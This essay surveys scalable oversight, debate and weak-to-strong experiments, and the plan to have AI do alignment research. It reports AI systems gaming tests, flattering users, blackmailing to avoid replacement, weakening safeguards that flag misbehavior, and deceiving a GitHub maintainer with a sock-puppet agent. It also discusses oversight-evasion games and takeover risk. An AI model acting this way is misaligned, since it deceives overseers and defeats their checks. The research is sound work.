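They also tried a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This helped a lot on chess puzzles and a little on language tasks, but not at all on reward modeling. *Trust Functions* (2026) later got better results from such chains by using a filter to predict which of the supervisor's labels were correct and keeping only those, and the gains accumulated as each student became the next teacher. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models, while AI agents working on the same problem recovered 97%.

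### Debate and the size of the gap

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The idea is that a weak judge can follow an argument between experts even if they couldn't have found the answer themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

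Their own study had 507 participants across five experiments. In the basic version, people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This supports using debate to help human judges, but the effect is modest. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve than the people with an adviser. Small groups with weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also tested whether a debate improved people's answers to a related question, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

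Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This unreliability matters because developers often use AI judges when a large training run has too many episodes for people to judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics, with a weaker AI judge supervising. Debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, but accuracy leveled off below what training on the correct answers could reach. The researchers suggested that pointing out a mistake, or exploiting the judge's blind spots, is easier to learn than convincing the judge of the right solution.

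In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. They rated general ability and skill at each game separately, because a model can be much more capable overall without being much better at deceiving a judge.

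They then estimated how well a chain of supervisors would work, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one that becomes the next supervisor. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 51% of the time. The estimates below are for a total gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
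|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success fell further with stronger systems. Debate did best because stronger judges judged better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts for current models, because the wargame was role-play in which another language model decided what happened, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. But the differences between games suggest that a method that works for answering questions may not work for checking code.

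### Known answers and honest models

Nearly all of these experiments needed somebody to know the right answer. Contractors knew where the bugs were because they had put them there, and Burns and colleagues had the correct labels. Without a known answer, it is hard to tell whether an assistant made people more accurate or just more critical, which is why Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in their summaries. A method that researchers choose because it does well on checkable tasks may do worse on the work that scalable oversight is meant for. Planted flaws are also limited to those a person thought of, and McAleese and colleagues warned that their inserted bugs were quite different from the errors models make naturally.

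Most of the models also had no reason to mislead anyone, and those that did had usually been told to. The debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had been trained to be truthful, so the researchers added a rule to stop both sides from drifting towards the same position. It is easier to catch a model that has been told to argue for a falsehood, against an opponent trying to expose it, than one that hides a flaw for its own reasons. Engels and colleagues also assumed that debaters oppose each other, though advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

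Training can also produce misleading behavior that no one asked for. In another 2026 experiment on mathematics that Carro and colleagues cite, debaters learned to exploit a weak AI judge while getting better at the problems. The debate-training researchers expect this to happen by default unless the rules restrict what debaters can do. In mathematics they can catch it by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, but on a task without known answers they would see only that the judge was giving higher scores.

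## Deployed models and the plan to have AI do alignment research

Leike wanted AI systems to do most alignment research, even though much of it has no known answers to check proposals against. He published the idea in March 2022, six months after the interview.

### The 2022 plan

Leike argued that people might never find a complete solution to alignment on their own, but could instead aim for an AI system good enough at research, and aligned well enough, to help them align more capable systems. He called this a minimal viable product, the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

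The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. Leike's team had more ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let a company turn computing power into alignment research. He wondered what the best of a hundred or a million ideas from a future language model would look like.

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the company's version that August in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It has three parts:

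1. Train models on human feedback. OpenAI already did this with InstructGPT, but didn't expect it to be enough for AGI.
2. Train models to help people evaluate other models, mainly through recursive reward modeling. One such model browsed the web and backed up its answers with quotes and links, so that people could check the facts.
3. Train models to do alignment research. People would do less and less of the research themselves and spend more of their time reviewing it.

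Leike said in 2023 that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and he doubted that anyone did. But he thought people only had to align the next generation of models, a much easier problem, and that generation could then help align the one after. The argument works like mathematical induction. The first model has to be trustworthy, and each trustworthy model has to be able to make its successor trustworthy, even when the successor gains abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI expected progress to be fairly continuous, but warned that after a sudden jump, most of the lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

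OpenAI also thought language models were well suited to alignment research because they had picked up a lot about human values from the internet and weren't independent agents with goals of their own. The second point was more reassuring in 2022 than it is in 2026, because models now do research as agents and have had far more reinforcement learning.

### Objections to the plan

A system capable of useful alignment research might already be dangerous. OpenAI listed this among the plan's limitations, and said that if it were true, its own systems wouldn't be much help. Leike answered that the AI doing the research could be fairly narrow. It would work with text and code, wouldn't need the open internet, and wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. These limits rule out some dangers, but the AI would also write the code that trains and tests its successors,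 so it could do serious harm without going online.

The work might also be too hard to check. A model trained on reviewers' approval may learn to produce research that merely looks promising. Suppose one idea in a thousand is good, and reviewers approve every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, they would approve 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so only about 9% of the approved ideas would be good. Generating more ideas wouldn't change that percentage. For half of the approved ideas to be good, reviewers would have to approve only 0.1% of the bad ones.

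AI reviewers could help, but a reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* argued that their mistakes would be too alike. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. Three copies of the same model could all miss it for the same reason, so the chance that all three miss it would stay close to 20%. The reader added that research involves small judgments throughout, including which results a model plots, so people can't check only the risky parts.

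In his post, Leike suggests having models try many things, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times. Replication is good at exposing lucky results but much less useful for catching a bias that every copy of the model shares.

Leike's more basic reason for confidence was that alignment research is his team's own field, so they should be able to understand the work of an AI researcher of roughly human ability, even if they couldn't follow a superintelligence. This is a good answer for the first such system. It gets weaker as the AI researchers improve, and by then people would have to rely on what the earlier systems had found.

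The third objection is that the same skills speed up AI development in general. Leike conceded this in 2022, because day-to-day alignment work is mostly the same as other machine learning research. He replied that companies would automate machine learning anyway once their models were good enough, so his project wouldn't change the overall pace. Even if he is right, alignment research might not keep up. In January 2026 he wrote that capabilities might start to improve much faster, which could leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

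### Superalignment and Leike's departure

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to carry out the plan. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. According to AXRP, the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and having it solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July to the effort.

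The team planned to use AI to search models for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in their internal workings. It also planned to try its tests on deliberately misaligned models. Experiments in which weak models supervised strong ones were among its first results.

Leike and Sutskever both resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. In posts on X, Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time. He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into security, monitoring and safety. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20%.

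This exposed a non-technical weakness in the plan. The plan turns computing power into alignment research, so it works only if a company is willing to use that computing power for alignment instead of products. Leike joined Anthropic at the end of May to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which is much the same program.

### Flattery and cheating in deployed models

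The plan starts with models trained on human feedback, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using them. On 25 April that year, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

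A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

main score + w × user score,

where w sets how much the users' ratings count. A frank answer gets 1.0 from the main reward model and 0.2 from users, and a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

At the higher weight, training favors the flattering answer, although neither answer has changed.

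All of this involved work that people could judge. Users were telling OpenAI whether they liked an answer, which isn't the same as whether it was good for them. Before release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked fine, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The company released it and later said this had been the wrong decision. Better assistance for evaluators wouldn't have been enough here, because OpenAI already had a useful warning from people and relied on the test and trial results instead.

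Automatic scoring has its own problems. Programmers often check code with tests, which run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model sometimes wrote code that just returned the expected results, or changed the tests to match its code. For instance, if a test checks the total of 2, 3 and 5, a program that always returns 10 will pass but give the wrong total for most other numbers. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed this behavior among the warning signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

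Newer agents still do this. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, 16% of the agents' successes on hard test tasks involved cheating. The rate in everyday work may be quite different. Cheating is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use agents as researchers, because someone would have to find and discard about one in six apparent successes.

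### AI systems as researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks with no human help. Its figures, given below, group tasks by how long they would probably take a person.

| Human time needed | Done unaided, March 2026 | Done unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied a lot with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the models may not account for the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes. The success rate would rise with no change in the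 models if researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers handed over more ambitious ones.

AI companies now turn computing power into research. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, and said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. In an informal poll about a year earlier, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25%. These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but the researchers clearly consider the agents useful.

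Most of these figures are about AI research in general. For alignment research, Leike reported in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. It could run standard experiments mostly by itself, and it did most of the transcript reading needed to find out how models had behaved. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models had been able to pass the brainstorming interview his team gives job candidates.

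The best result so far is probably the weak-to-strong experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents far outdid human researchers. The agents had a numerical score for how well each idea had worked, which much alignment research lacks. Leike proposes making more of the field measurable. Researchers can already score weak-to-strong methods by the share of the performance gap recovered, and security measures by having AI systems attack them. For other topics, he suggested writing detailed grading rules and refining them until they are hard to cheat.

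Cheating is a risk there too. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) gives the rate at which Claude tried to cheat as 2.4%. Even that rate would mean about 24 attempts in a thousand, and automation is meant to run far more experiments than people can check. A more worrying case happened inside OpenAI, which disclosed in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI systems, as EconoTimes reported. In Leike's plan, agents would work on this kind of safeguard.

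The objection about speed also has better evidence now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

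OpenAI seems to be putting more work into safety. The workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The company attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving over from other work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. These are staffing decisions, and automating research does not guarantee that a company will keep making them.

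### How safe are the models of 2026?

Leike wrote in January that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which researchers give an AI investigator a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and the investigator tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then scores what happened. On this measure, the Claude models from late 2025 were much better aligned than those from May 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved.

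He was most impressed by how well simple fixes worked. Most of the earlier models he discussed would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this sort of behavior, and the blackmail rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Leike called automated auditing very imperfect. A developer that uses audit scores to guide training may end up with a model that does well on audits and less well elsewhere. Models can also behave better when they recognize a test. Leike's team investigated this and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less, which is some evidence that its good scores weren't just a result of recognizing tests.

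Few people dispute that models have become better aligned, but they disagree about how much can be inferred from this about future models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have been better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

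METR took up part of that question in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that its models' known faults would do little harm and that they were very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of their behavior. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

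METR's review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't conclusive. But if METR is right, the main source of safety is disappearing as the models improve. Leike's evidence doesn't really address this concern, because it shows that developers can correct bad behavior they have found, and METR is worried about behavior they may have missed.

Paul Christiano, who worked with Leike on the 2017 experiments with human feedback and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, is much more worried. He opened his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and that people would be unable to stop them (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

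Christiano's example was an agent running on Claude during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its assignment, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, where a human maintainer stood in its way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent hid what it had done, then set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. One incident can't establish how likely a takeover is, but this one shows an agent deceiving a person who could check its work, and Leike's plan depends on such people.

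A week later Christiano gave more precise estimates to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers don't slow down. These are personal judgments, not results from a model that others could test. He expected better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach was more likely than not to keep a superintelligence under control. Beyond that, he said, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves as progress speeds up.

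That is close to what Leike proposed in 2022, but Christiano expects it to be much more rushed. Leike expects the AI researcher to come from small improvements to existing models, which gives people time to update their safeguards along the way. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that saw its models going wrong might feel unable to stop, because a rival could steal the work and carry on.
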